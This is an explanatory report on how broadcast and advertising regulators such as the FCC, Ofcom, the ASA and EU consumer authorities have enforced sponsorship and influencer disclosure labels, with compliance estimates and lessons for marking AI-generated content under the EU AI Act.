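# How Well Media Regulators Have Enforced Disclosure Labels, and What That Implies for Marking AI-Generated Content

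## What are disclosure labels, and who enforces them?

A disclosure label is a visible or audible notice that tells people a fact they could not otherwise know about a piece of content, most often that somebody paid for it. Broadcasting and advertising rules have required such labels for decades, and the European Union now requires them for some content that artificial intelligence (AI) makes or alters.

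Audiences need disclosure labels because paid and unpaid content can look or sound the same. Listeners can't tell whether a tourist board paid for a radio programme praising Portuguese beaches, so the station names the sponsor on air. In product placement, a company pays a channel or programme-maker to include its products in a programme, according to *Product placement on TV*, a leaflet from the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom. For example, a car manufacturer might pay for a character in a drama to mention one of its cars. The channel must then show a logo at the start and end of the programme and after each advertising break. The logo appears for three seconds each time, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law. If the programme-maker had bought the car or got it free as a prop, the channel wouldn't have to show the logo.

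An influencer (someone brands pay to promote goods to their followers) puts "AD" at the start of a caption or switches on the platform's "Paid partnership" tag. A political advert carries a line naming the campaign or group that paid for it. In France, an advertiser who slims a model's body on a computer has to print "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) with the picture.

In all these cases, the people who know the fact must disclose it, and they often have a reason not to. A brand, for example, hires an influencer partly because a recommendation from a person sounds more sincere than one from a company. Someone outside the deal therefore has to check for disclosure.

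### Three kinds of enforcer

A media regulator, such as the UK's Ofcom, is a public authority that supervises broadcasters and, increasingly, video platforms and influencers. It regulates television and radio through licences. Broadcasters need a licence to operate, so the regulator knows who and where they are and can attach conditions. One condition is that broadcasters take reasonable steps to keep the adverts they air within the rules. To meet it, they have set up and funded two clearance centres, Clearcast for television and Radiocentre for radio, which check the vast majority of adverts before they air, according to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator.

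Consumer and competition authorities enforce general law against misleading customers, which applies to retailers as much as media companies. They cannot grant or revoke licences. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) does this work; the Federal Trade Commission does similar work in the United States. Lewis Silkin's *ASA publishes new report on influencer transparency* (2025), a law firm's briefing, traces the duty to identify adverts to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules came into force in April 2025. The firm expects the CMA to step in where a breach is egregious or does consumers enough harm. Another law firm's note, RPC's *CMA and ASA publish updated influencer guidance on social-media endorsements*, notes that the Act strengthened the CMA's powers to fine.

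The ASA belongs to a third type, the industry self-regulator. Advertisers, agencies and media owners pay for the system and write its rules through a sister body, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP). The ASA judges cases independently, and advertisers cannot opt out of its rulings. It cannot fine anyone, but it can require an advertiser to change or withdraw an advert, and it can publicly name influencers who break the rules. CAP can also ask platforms to take an advert down, and companies such as Google, Meta and TikTok have volunteered to do so when CAP notifies them of a clear-cut breach. If these measures fail, the ASA can refer the advertiser to Trading Standards, the officials who enforce consumer law. Trading Standards then decides for itself whether to investigate, as the ASA notes in *Trading Standards referrals*.

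The case for this arrangement is speed and cost. In *Self-regulation and co-regulation*, the ASA argues that it can act quickly, that it keeps cases out of the courts, and that most advertisers prefer to work within the system. In 2022 it resolved 33,350 complaints about 21,955 adverts. By its own count, 31,227 adverts were changed or removed that year, including through its proactive work. One worry is that advertisers who do not mind bad publicity face a threat only from the public authorities that back the ASA.

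The roles of the ASA, Ofcom and the CMA overlap. Since November 2004 the ASA has regulated television and radio adverts day to day under contract from Ofcom, which remains legally responsible. An influencer who hides a payment can break both CAP's code and the 2024 Act with the same post, and so answer to both the ASA and the CMA.

These bodies differ most in how many people they have to watch. Clearing adverts in advance works for television because there are only a few routes by which an advert can get on air. CAP estimates that many millions of adverts, if not billions, are online at any one time, and nobody needs a licence to post one.

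### Measuring compliance and detection

The basic measure of a labelling rule is its compliance rate, the share of content needing a label that carries an adequate one. Suppose influencers publish 200 paid posts in a month and 120 have an adequate label. The compliance rate is 60%, and the other 80 posts are breaches.

Now suppose the regulator runs software over the posts and it flags 50 as unlabelled adverts, of which inspectors confirm 40. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real breaches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Recall is the share of real breaches that get flagged, here 40 out of 80, or 50%. It is easy to raise one by letting the other fall. Software that flagged all 200 posts would have a recall of 100%, but its precision would drop to 40%, and inspectors would spend most of their time on people who had done nothing wrong.

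These numbers are uncertain. The compliance rate depends on how strictly the checker interprets "adequate". If 30 of the 120 labels sat behind a "more" button and the checker refused to count them, the rate would fall from 60% to 45%. Recall is even harder to measure because the regulator has no list of the 40 breaches its software missed. It can examine the 50 posts the software flagged, but it can only estimate how many breaches the software missed by searching a sample of posts some other way.

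### How well people do without a label

Labels would matter little if audiences could work out for themselves what the labels disclose. The ASA commissioned the research firm MTM to find out whether they can, and published a summary, *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2026). The full report of the same name (2025) gives the details. After group discussions and interviews, MTM surveyed 1,900 people in the UK aged 13 to 64 in July 2025. Participants scrolled through mock Instagram and TikTok feeds that mixed adverts with ordinary posts, and gave a gut reaction to each post: "not an ad", "maybe an ad" or "definitely an ad". Each person saw four of eight real influencer adverts. MTM randomly varied only the label on each advert, so any difference in the answers should come from the label.

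Adverts posted by brands themselves were the easiest to spot, and 74% of responses to them were "definitely an ad". For influencer adverts the figure was 54%, while 27% of responses were that the post was not an advert. People also mistook other content for adverts, with 51% answering "definitely an ad" for genuine, unpaid reviews and two in five doing so for a BBC news story.

Viewers seem to be poor at recognising influencer adverts. They recognised 54% of them, and in a feed with equal numbers of influencer adverts and genuine reviews, about 51% of the items they identified as adverts would be adverts, roughly what tossing a coin would achieve. Yet 52% had agreed that influencer advertising is as easy to recognise as adverts that come directly from brands.

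The exact figures may be unreliable, because the test used only four reviews and MTM had told people to look for adverts, which probably made them more suspicious than usual. That would inflate both the false alarms and the share of real adverts they caught, so people may well miss more adverts in ordinary scrolling.

On average, labels help people recognise adverts less than one might hope. Without a label, 49% of responses to the influencer adverts were "definitely an ad", compared with 57% when "AD" appeared at the front of the caption. The tag "#gifted" scored 48%, no better than having no label. TikTok's "Commission paid" label, which exists only on TikTok, reached 70%, but the four TikTok posts were easier to recognise even without a label, averaging about 62%. The label therefore added about 8 points, the same as "AD".

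The effect of labels varied a lot from post to post. One woman's TikTok video for the chemist's chain Boots was so plainly a sales pitch that at least 80% recognised it as an advert whatever the label. An Instagram post of travel pictures, in which the influencer wore clothes from Gap, was much less obvious. Only 29% were sure it was an advert when it had no label, compared with 46% when it was labelled "Paid partnership". Only about 110 to 120 people saw each of those two versions, and "Paid partnership" was the best of the eight labels tried on that post, so some of the 17-point gap is probably due to chance. Still, it makes sense that labels help most when the content itself doesn't make clear that it is an advert. In its summary, the ASA calls disclosure a "critical mechanism" for clarity, which seems too strong for the average case but about right for posts like the Gap one.

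Reactions to single posts also don't show the collective effect of labels. When nearly everyone complies, a missing label is evidence that a post is unpaid. If the 200 paid posts described earlier, 80 of them unlabelled, appear alongside 100 genuine unpaid recommendations, an unlabelled recommendation has a 44% chance (80 in 180) of being a hidden advert. At 95% compliance, the chance falls to 9% (10 in 110). At 60%, honest reviewers suffer too, because readers have no good way to tell their posts from hidden adverts.

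People say they want labels. In the ASA's survey, 80% agreed that clear labelling is essential for identifying influencer adverts. Television viewers seem to feel much the same. In research that the law firm Wiggin describes in *Ofcom publishes research on viewers' attitudes towards commercial references in TV programmes*, participants wanted to be able to tell advertising from programming, and often did not know which references in a programme were paid for.

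### Labels for people, marks for software

Labels on AI-generated content disclose how it was made. They can be machine-readable marks, which people normally don't notice but software can read to tell that AI made or altered the content. Such a mark may be a watermark, embedded in the pixels, sound or words themselves, or signed metadata, a cryptographically signed record attached to the file that states how the content was made.

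A mark therefore cannot replace a label. IP STARS, a publication on intellectual property, noted that the European Commission's draft guidelines placed no express duty on anyone to make the mark perceptible to humans, and asked how often people check a picture's origin in a detection tool. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that people must be able to perceive the disclosure of a deepfake without any technical tool, so whoever publishes one cannot rely on the mark in the file alone. *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content*, from Digital Watch, reports that the Commission has also issued a set of EU icons that publishers may use as visible labels.

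The EU's AI Act divides the duties for marking AI-generated content between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. If an advertising agency uses a company's video generator to make a clip of a famous footballer praising a drink, the company is the provider and the agency, rather than its individual designers, is the deployer. A teenager who makes the same clip for friends is neither, and has no duty under the Act. Someone who regularly earns money from such clips is a deployer, even if they work alone.

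Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate and deployers to tell people when content is a deepfake. Providers whose systems were on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

Article 3 of the Act defines a deepfake as an image, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles existing people, places, objects, entities or events, and that someone could wrongly take for real. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. Whether something is a deepfake also depends on what its audience expects. Computer-made scenery in a feature film is unlikely to be a deepfake, because cinema audiences do not take it for a record of real events, but the same scenery in a clip that passes for news footage could well be one.

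National market surveillance authorities, which check products against EU law, do most of the enforcing. Their task has little in common with checking the logo on a television drama, but the same three questions apply to every regime that relies on labels or marks: how often the required notice appears, how anyone finds out when it is missing, and what happens to whoever left it off.

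## How have regulators enforced sponsorship and product-placement rules on radio and television?

Since 1927, American law has required radio stations to identify whoever pays for their programmes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US radio and television stations, has enforced the requirement since 1934. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed twelve years of the FCC's cases in *Broadcast and Cable Television* (2013).

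### From complaint to penalty at the FCC

A US station that accepts money, goods or services for airing something must announce the payment and name the payer. One announcement per programme is enough, even in a half-hour infomercial, and an ordinary commercial needs none because its sponsor is obvious. Product placement calls for more judgement. A drama can use a car supplied free by a carmaker in a chase without any announcement, but if a character remarks on how fast the car is, the station must name the carmaker.

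The rule also covers payola, the practice of secretly paying a DJ to play particular records. Congress revised the law in 1960, largely because of payola scandals. A DJ who takes such money must tell the station, and the station must tell its listeners.

Enforcement usually starts with a complaint from the public. GAO describes the FCC as "not a monitoring agency", although the FCC can also open a case after its own research or a query from Congress. According to the FCC's guide to payola complaints, a complainant has to supply the station, programme, date and time. The FCC dismisses complaints that don't identify a particular broadcast. A manager in its Enforcement Bureau reads the rest and assigns them to lawyers, who open cases and assess whether the alleged facts, if true, would break the rules.

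If the alleged facts would break the rules, the FCC sends the station a letter of inquiry to notify it of the investigation and request evidence, such as a video of the broadcast. The FCC can then drop the case, admonish the station, fine it or, in principle, refuse to renew its licence. It can also negotiate a consent decree, a settlement in which the company pays a sum and adopts a compliance plan.

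Few sponsorship cases end in a penalty. From 2000 to 2011 the FCC opened 369, about 31 a year and just over 1% of the caseload of the division that handled them. It closed 101 without sending a letter of inquiry. It sent 242 letters, closed 195 of those cases without a penalty, and took enforcement action in 22, fewer than two a year. The figures don't add up exactly because the FCC merged some cases and had not finished others. GAO published only totals for the period, so the year-to-year trend is unknown.

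The penalties varied widely. In 2011 the FCC fined KMSP-TV in Minnesota $4,000 for airing a video news release, a ready-made news story that an outside organisation supplies free, without saying who had supplied it. In 2007 it fined Sonshine Family Television $40,000, or $4,000 a broadcast, for not naming the sponsor of ten broadcasts that included discussion of the federal "No Child Left Behind" education programme. Ten companies signed consent decrees and paid between $12,000 and $4 million each. The smallest and largest of these payments were both for pay-for-play on radio.

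Cases that ended in a fine or a decree took between 10 and 61 months. Cases that the FCC dropped after a letter of inquiry took a median of 38 months, and it generally didn't tell the station it had done so. FCC officials told GAO that this was because they might want to reopen a case, closing one could look like approval, and writing individual letters would cost too much. These reasons are understandable, but a station that hears nothing doesn't learn whether it broke the rule. In 2011 the FCC set a target of resolving 90% of sponsorship cases within 15 months. Officials said it narrowly missed the target, which it dropped the following year.

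Some of the uncertainty comes from the rule itself. Many broadcasters think of video news releases as press releases, which need no label, while the FCC thinks they generally need labels if they promote a brand more than the story requires. The FCC asked for comments on the question in 2005 but had not acted on them by 2013.

The group named as the sponsor of a political advert may be a front for someone else. CommLawCenter, a blog on US communications law, reported a complaint that centred on the relationship between the NextGen Climate Action Committee and the investor Tom Steyer. The FCC accepted that the station's reporters may have come across facts that raised questions about who the real sponsor was, but it declined to pursue the station, citing "sensitive First Amendment interests".

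### The Sinclair case

The FCC's largest sponsorship case began in April 2016 with an anonymous complaint, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. The complainant alleged that Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the biggest owners of US television stations, was airing "compensated stories as news content" about a Utah cancer institute on behalf of the Huntsman Cancer Foundation.

Sinclair's Salt Lake City station, KUTV, had produced the material, according to Deseret News' *KUTV owner fined $13.4 million over Huntsman Cancer Foundation advertising* (2017). It aired more than 1,700 times in 2016, on 64 Sinclair stations and 13 owned by other companies. Some of it was 60- to 90-second stories that looked like ordinary local news, and the rest was half-hour programmes, according to an FCC release reprinted by Pipeline. Sinclair had to label the material on its own stations and tell the other 13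 that the Huntsman Cancer Foundation was paying for it. The FCC found that Sinclair had apparently done neither.

In December 2017 the FCC proposed fining Sinclair Broadcast Group $13,376,200 for breaking sponsorship rules (*Sinclair Broadcast Group, Inc*, 2017). It started with $4,000 for each of 1,723 violations, or $6,892,000. It then nearly doubled the sum, to about $7,760 a broadcast, because of the gravity of the conduct and Sinclair's history of breaking other rules, according to Next TV's *FCC Proposes $13M Sinclair Fine Over Paid Programming*. The two Democratic commissioners dissented because they thought the fine was too small. *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr* (2017) supported the fine and called it the largest the agency had ever proposed for a breach of the sponsorship rules.

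Sinclair (2017) called the fine unreasonable and the missing labels "a result of simple human error". The FCC's count of violations isn't enough to determine whether the omissions were accidental. If a producer leaves a label off one story and 77 stations air it, there are at least 77 violations but possibly only one decision. The count shows how far the unlabelled material spread, which matters to viewers, but it is weak evidence of how many people chose to hide the payment.

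In May 2020 Sinclair agreed to pay $48 million, twice the previous record for a broadcaster, to settle three FCC investigations. Only one concerned disclosure labels. The other two concerned what Sinclair had told the FCC about its failed attempt to buy Tribune Media, and whether it had negotiated in good faith with the pay-TV companies that carry its channels. The FCC's *Commission Adopts Order and Enters into Consent Decree with Sinclair Broadcast Group* (2020) gives only the total, so it doesn't show how much of the payment was for the labeling case.

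Eggerton's *Sinclair Consent Decree Could Be Released in 'Next Few Days'* attributed $13 million of Sinclair's $48 million settlement to the sponsorship case and $35 million to the other two investigations. Multichannel News' *FCC Releases $48 Million Sinclair Consent Decree*, published after the decree's release, also gives $13 million for the sponsorship case. On those figures, the sponsorship case accounts for about 27% of the total, so citing $48 million as the amount paid over undisclosed sponsorship overstates it by a factor of almost four.

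Sinclair admitted breaking the sponsorship rules but made no such admission in the other two matters. It accepted a compliance plan covering all three. Sinclair paid roughly what the FCC had proposed in 2017, so it gained little by holding out, but the case took just over four years from complaint to settlement.

Sinclair's licences were also at stake, though mainly because of the Tribune deal. Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, rejected some critics' calls to revoke them as politically motivated and contrary to the First Amendment, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *Sinclair Agrees to Record-Setting $48 Million FCC Consent Decree*. Starks (2020) noted in his dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*, that Sinclair's first renewal applications were due about two weeks later. An administrative judge had suggested that a renewal would be a proper time to examine whether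 the company had been honest with the FCC, but the settlement ruled that out. Starks feared that companies would conclude they could "get away with almost anything" by paying enough.

Paying a penalty doesn't always stop a company from breaking the rule again. The radio group Cumulus Media paid $540,000 in 2016 under a consent decree, and in January 2021 the FCC fined it another $233,000 for further sponsorship violations, according to *Cumulus Media Fined $233,000 For Sponsorship Identification Violations* (Venta, 2021). Cumulus's existing agreement with the regulator may have helped bring the second case to light, since such agreements give companies reasons to look for their own mistakes.

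The FCC settled with Sinclair again in June 2025, this time over limits on advertising during children's programmes. Sinclair paid $500,000 to resolve a $2.6 million fine. In return, the FCC ended a years-long delay in renewing the licences of nearly all Sinclair's stations, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Settles $2.6 Million Forfeiture Against Sinclair for $500,000* (2025). Stations can keep broadcasting while they await renewal, but the delay evidently gave Sinclair a reason to settle.

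Communications Daily also reports that Brendan Carr, by then the FCC's chairman, cited the delay as a precedent for his own actions against CBS. A regulator that can delay licences over missing labels can also use that power against things its chairman dislikes, which may be one reason to prefer fines.

### Ofcom and the product-placement logo

Ofcom's cases depend on recordings. British licence conditions require television channels to record all their output and keep the recordings for 60 days. Radio stations must keep theirs for 42 days, and both must give them to Ofcom on request. Viewers normally have 20 working days to complain, so the recording should still exist when a complaint arrives. American stations have no general duty to record their output, but they keep a public file that includes details of the political adverts they have sold.

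Once Ofcom has a recording, it can ask the broadcaster about any commercial deal behind the programme. It then considers the broadcaster's arguments and publishes its decision in a regular bulletin. Ofcom takes no further action on most breaches and reserves fines for those it considers serious, deliberate, repeated or reckless.

In an episode of the Channel 4 soap *Hollyoaks* shown on E4 on 18 February 2025, a character remembers that he needs to check his ClearScore app because his son wants a laptop. ClearScore, a financial technology company, had a placement agreement with Channel 4. According to Wiggin's *Channel 4 held in breach of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code in Hollyoaks*, Channel 4 argued that the story justified the references, that ClearScore had no editorial input and that the channel had clearly signalled the placement to viewers. In July Ofcom found the references promotional and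 unduly prominent (*Hollyoaks, E4, 18 February 2025, 19:00*, 2025). Ofcom took just under five months, half as long as the FCC took to impose its fastest penalty, although a published finding takes less work than a fine.

The *Hollyoaks* breach therefore did not involve a missing logo. Ofcom requires a label and also limits how far a labelled product may intrude, and its published product-placement cases often concern the second requirement. According to BizAsiaLive's *NTV in breach over sponsorship rule*, the accountant who presented an advice programme on the channel NTV owned the firm sponsoring it, and the channel offered to show the placement logo in future. The logo would not have solved the problem, because Ofcom's code bans product placement in consumer advice programmes.

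Ofcom may need to see a contract as well as a recording to establish whether a deal exists. When it examined coverage of the Brit Asia Awards, in which 14 of the 15 awards each had a different sponsor, the channel gave it a template of its contract with the sponsors. The contract showed that the references to them met the definition of product placement, according to BizAsiaLive's *Ofcom raps Brit Asia TV for Brit Asia Awards*.

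Sometimes a broadcaster has no product-placement contract for the regulator to examine. Ofcom asked Sky and Channel 4 whether the Rolex logos in their coverage of the Singapore Grand Prix were product placement. Neither had such an agreement, because Formula One's management supplied the pictures and obliged both to carry them (Advanced Television, 2018). Ofcom cleared Sky, which had shown the event live, but found Channel 4 in breach for giving the logo undue prominence in edited highlights, where it could have cut the logo out (Wilkins, 2018, *Ofcom decision regarding the undue product placement of two broadcasters*).

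In a case about live rugby that Ofcom decided in January 2025, Sky said there would be "many occasions" when a British broadcaster did not know what deals an overseas producer had made (Ofcom, *Live Rugby Championship, Sky Sports Main Event, 17 August 2024, 08:05*, 2025). Ofcom cleared Sky. So even in broadcasting, the licence holder may not know about the deal that a label is supposed to disclose.

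Ofcom fined the channel Life TV £100,000 over programmes shown in 2005 and 2006, when the regulator's code still banned product placement. Ofcom also warned NTV after a sponsor's product appeared in an imported programme without editorial justification. According to BizAsiaLive's *NTV rapped for product placement error*, Ofcom concluded that NTV's compliance procedures had a "systemic problem" and put the channel on notice of possible further action.

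### Why licensing helps

These cases suggest why a labelling rule is easier to enforce in broadcasting than almost anywhere else. The regulator knows who every broadcaster is and can demand the recording and the contract. A broadcaster that refuses breaks its licence conditions, even if the programme did not need a label.

Broadcasters also stay in business for decades and need the regulator to renew their licences, so most have good reason to cooperate. Those GAO interviewed said they checked programmes before airing them, sometimes asked producers for a sponsorship announcement when a product seemed too prominent, and tended to err on the side of caution. They called the rules manageable. This is believable because the rules had barely changed in decades and labelling one programme costs very little, although broadcasters would be likely to say the same to an auditor anyway.

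This enforcement depends on the broadcaster's licence, and the rules are much weaker for services without one. GAO noted that the FCC had never ruled on whether the sponsorship requirements apply to programmes on cable networks, as opposed to channels that a cable operator runs itself. In Britain, the code's general bans on promoting products and giving them undue prominence don't apply to on-demand services other than BBC iPlayer, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom clear Sky over product promotion during live rugby broadcast* (2025). The firm thought the rugby decision might have been very different if the match had been on another kind of platform.

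### What the case counts leave out

Relying on complaints works badly for breaches the audience can't see. Viewers can recognise and report swearing before the watershed, but those who mistake a paid story for news don't know there is anything to report. An insider or a journalist usually has to reveal the payment first. The Sinclair material aired more than 1,700 times on 77 stations, yet the FCC's investigation began with one anonymous complaint.

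Complaints can surge after a payment becomes public. In 2007 the FCC received more than 18,000 complaints about one host who had discussed "No Child Left Behind" on radio and television without disclosing the sponsorship, and it opened three cases. The number of complaints evidently reflects how notorious an incident is, not how often such incidents occur.

The regulator did not uncover Australia's best-known case either. In 1999 the television programme *Media Watch* revealed that the Sydney radio host John Laws had a paid agreement with the association representing Australia's banks, which he had previously criticised on air. After an inquiry, the broadcasting regulator required presenters of current affairs programmes on commercial radio to disclose such deals on air and stations to keep a register of them. A register helps because the regulator can compare it with what a presenter says,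 but it won't include a deal that the presenter hides from the station.

GAO's count of FCC cases doesn't show how often stations broke the sponsorship rule. The United States has more than 10,000 licensed radio stations. If one in a thousand had broken the rule once a year, there would have been about 120 breaches between 2000 and 2011, and the FCC's 22 enforcement actions would have covered nearly one in five. If every station had broken it once a year, there would have been more than 120,000 breaches, and the FCC would have acted on about one in 5,500. GAO also warned that the total of 369 cases may leave out complaints that reached the FCC through other divisions.

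Neither the FCC nor Ofcom appears to have published a compliance rate based on a random sample of broadcasts. The record consists of cases that somebody noticed, so the share of sponsored programmes that carry the right label is unknown. It is probably high for the big national channels, which have lawyers and much to lose, and probably lower for small stations and for material from outside producers. This is a guess based on incentives and a few cases.

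Ofcom could measure compliance with the logo rule fairly cheaply, since broadcasters already keep the recordings. It would first have to ask for the contracts behind a large random sample of recent programmes, including those that show no logo, because otherwise it would measure only the broadcasters that had already disclosed something. It could then pick 500 programmes with product placement at random from that sample and watch them. If 10 lacked the logo, the compliance rate would be 98%, with a margin of error of roughly one percentage point either way. This method would still miss deals that overseas producers had never mentioned to the broadcaster.

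## How often are paid posts labelled online?

Nobody seems to have measured how often broadcasters show the product-placement logo, but regulators and academics have made several estimates of how often influencers properly label paid posts. These range from about 4% to about 60%, largely because the studies counted different things.

### The European sweep

In February 2024 the European Commission published the results of a sweep, a coordinated check of a chosen sample of accounts or posts over a short period. Consumer authorities in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland checked the posts of 576 influencers, nearly all of whom were on Instagram. They found that 97% posted commercial content but only 20% "systematically" disclosed it as advertising, according to the announcement reprinted as *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* by ICPEN, an international network of consumer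 authorities.

The 20% is a share of influencers, not of posts. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2024) mistakenly described the sample as "576 posts by influencers", which would imply that four in five adverts had no label. The authorities did not measure that. An influencer who labelled nine adverts out of ten could be among the other 80%.

The authorities also found that 38% of the influencers did not use the platforms' own labels, such as Instagram's "Paid partnership" tag, and preferred words like "collaboration" (16%) or "partnership" (15%), or simply thanked the brand (11%). Only 40% kept the disclosure visible for the whole advert, and on 34% of profiles viewers could see it without clicking "read more" or scrolling. So part of the problem was that some labels were vague or hard to see.

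About 40% of the influencers promoted their own products, services or brands, and 60% of those did not disclose this consistently or at all. Failing to disclose it may be less harmful than hiding a payment, since followers can often tell that a make-up artist who sells lipstick under her own name profits from it. The ASA does not require a label when the connection is that obvious, so its inspectors might have passed some of these posts.

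The Commission did not say in its announcement how the authorities picked the 576 influencers. If they favoured influencers they already suspected, 20% is too low an estimate for influencers in general.

### The British figures

The ASA first counted how many adverts were labelled over three weeks in September 2020, when it checked more than 24,000 Instagram Stories (posts that disappear after a day) from 122 British accounts. Only 35% of the adverts were clearly labelled, according to the ASA's *Putting influencers on notice after monitoring sweep reveals widespread failure to disclose advertising*. Critics objected that the ASA had chosen accounts that people had complained about, which were likely to be worse than most.

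For its second exercise, in 2024, the ASA added TikTok and a random sample. The ASA's *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025) covers three groups: the 122 accounts from the first exercise, accounts that had recently attracted complaints or sanctions, and 212 accounts drawn at random from a database of British influencers. The random accounts all had at least 50,000 followers. The ASA drew similar numbers of them from each of 13 follower bands, so very large accounts are overrepresented in the random sample.

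The main compliance figure comes from the random group. The ASA selected 3,734 pieces of the group's content, and an AI model set aside 1,715 as unlikely to be advertising. Staff reviewed the other 2,019 and judged 769 to be adverts, of which 438 (57%) had an adequate label. The rate was 55% on Instagram and 60% on TikTok, a difference that could be due to chance. Of all 769 adverts, 9% had an inadequate label and 34% had none, according to the ASA's summary of *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media*.

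An adequate label had to be clear, upfront and timely. Staff accepted "Ad", "#ad" and the platforms' own tags, but not "gifted", "affiliate", "collab", "brand ambassador" or a personalised discount code on its own. When they were unsure and no earlier ruling applied, they counted the label as adequate, so the 57% figure is slightly high.

The AI model could have inflated the compliance rate further. Labels help identify adverts, so any adverts the model wrongly discarded were probably unlabelled. If 5% of the 1,715 discarded pieces were hidden adverts, there would be 86 more breaches and the compliance rate would fall to 51%. Sampling error adds at least three or four percentage points of uncertainty either way, and probably more, because adverts from the same account tend to be similar.

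Travel was one of the worst sectors for labelling in 2024, so the ASA checked it again. *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026) covers 531 posts from November 2025, by travel influencers and a random selection of others. The ASA judged 276 of the posts to be travel adverts. Of these, only 20% had an adequate label, 11% had an inadequate one and 69% had none. Influencers often failed to label posts about trips that a brand had paid for or given them, or used words such as "hosted" or "invite" instead. The ASA describes the sample as curated, so the 20% is not evidence that labelling in general got worse after 2024. The findings do suggest that a national average can hide sectors where most adverts are unlabelled.

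### Estimates that don't rely on regulators

Academics have mostly had to work out for themselves which posts are adverts. This is easier with affiliate links, which pay the creator a commission when somebody buys through them, because the link shows that money is involved. Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty (2018), in *Endorsements on Social Media*, searched more than 500,000 YouTube videos and 2.1 million Pinterest pins and found that only about 10% of the affiliate content had any disclosure.

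Sun, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Trust to Transactions*, looked for affiliate links in 2 million YouTube videos from 2015 to 2024. Their software followed links to the shop, which catches shortened links that a search for known web addresses would miss. Among about 140,000 English-language videos with affiliate links, 54% had no disclosure. Only 12% clearly met American standards, which the researchers took to mean that the text said the creator earned money and made plain which links paid. The rest had partial disclosures, such as "support me by clicking below" or "some of the links below are affiliate links".

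Sun and colleagues read only the text around each video, so they count a YouTuber who mentioned the commission aloud but not in writing as non-compliant. They justify this by the Federal Trade Commission's advice that a disclosure should appear in the same form as the promotion. Most of the videos came from links posted on Reddit, so they are not a random sample of YouTube.

Unusually, Dutch law has since July 2022 required influencers with more than 500,000 followers who regularly post videos for money to register with the media regulator. *Across Platforms and Languages* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2024) collected 292,315 Instagram, YouTube and TikTok posts by the 150 influencers on the register. It sorted labels into "green" ones, which met the Dutch advertising code by using the platform's tag or putting a recognised word among the first five words, and "yellow" ones, such as "#partner",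 which did not meet the code.

Of the posts, 6.5% had a green or yellow label. That figure doesn't measure compliance, since most posts may not have been adverts. Gui and colleagues therefore looked at the 13,917 posts whose wording showed that they contained affiliate marketing, and found that about 90% had neither label. This doesn't show how well people follow the current rules, because the posts go back as far as 2007, long before anybody had to register. The researchers could also see the platform's tag only on Instagram, so they will have missed some labels on YouTube and TikTok.

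The lowest estimate covers all kinds of paid posts on Twitter. For *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed* (2025), Ershov, He and Seiler collected more than 100 million posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 brands. Only 773,393 had a label such as "#ad". They then trained software to tell labelled adverts from posts containing everyday phrases like "laugh out loud", and it classed 24% of the remaining unlabelled posts as adverts.

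Some of the flagged posts were not adverts, and the researchers corrected for such errors. On posts whose type they already knew, the software wrongly flagged 8.2% of ordinary posts and caught 89.2% of adverts. If *s* is the true share of adverts, the software should flag 0.892*s* + 0.082(1 − *s*) of the posts. It flagged 0.24 of them, so *s* is about 0.195. After adding back the ordinary posts used in training, the researchers estimated that there were about 19 million hidden adverts, or 96% of all adverts.

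The software can analyse a post's wording but not the contract behind it, so it may misclassify a happy customer who shares a discount code for nothing as someone the brand has paid. The everyday posts used for training were also chattier than most, which would make the software too quick to classify a plain post as an advert. Ershov and colleagues therefore trained a second version, using a random sample of all unlabelled posts, hidden adverts included, as the "ordinary" examples. This version would tend to miss adverts, but it still estimated that 82% of adverts were unlabelled.

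Unlabelled posts outnumber labelled ones by 130 to 1 in these data, so the estimate will be high even if only a small share of them are hidden adverts. If one unlabelled post in 130 were a hidden advert, half of all the adverts would have no label. The 82% estimate would be reached if about one in 30 were. The data include posts by anyone who mentioned a brand, however few followers they had, so the difference from the ASA's 57% is probably due partly to who was posting, as well as to how the researchers counted.

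### Why the figures differ

| What was checked | How it was chosen | What counted as labelled | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 European influencers, results published 2024 | By national authorities | Advertising disclosed "systematically" | 20% of influencers |
| Adverts on 122 British Instagram accounts, 2020 | Accounts with past complaints | Clear label | 35% of adverts |
| 769 adverts on British accounts, 2024 | At random within follower bands | Clear, upfront label | 57% of adverts |
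| 276 British travel adverts, 2025 | Curated | Clear, upfront label | 20% of adverts |
| 13,917 Dutch affiliate posts, up to 2023 | All influencers on the register | Any disclosure word or tag | About 10% of posts |
| About 140,000 YouTube videos with affiliate links, 2015–2024 | Mostly videos shared on Reddit | Clear about the payment and the links | 12% of videos |
| Twitter adverts for 268 brands, 2014–2021 | All posts naming the brands | A hashtag such as "#ad" | 4% of adverts |

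The two most quoted figures, the Commission's 20% and the ASA's 57%, could both be true of the same posts. Suppose ten influencers each publish ten adverts. Two label all of theirs, and the other eight label half. Then 60% of the adverts are labelled, but only 20% of the influencers label systematically. It would also be true that 80% of the influencers left at least one advert unlabelled, which sounds worse than either of the other figures.

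The "systematic" test also becomes harder to pass the longer an influencer is monitored. If lapses are independent, an influencer with a 90% chance of labelling each advert has a 35% chance of labelling all of ten adverts, but only a 4% chance of labelling all of thirty. Two authorities that checked equally careful influencers for different lengths of time would therefore report different rates of systematic labelling.

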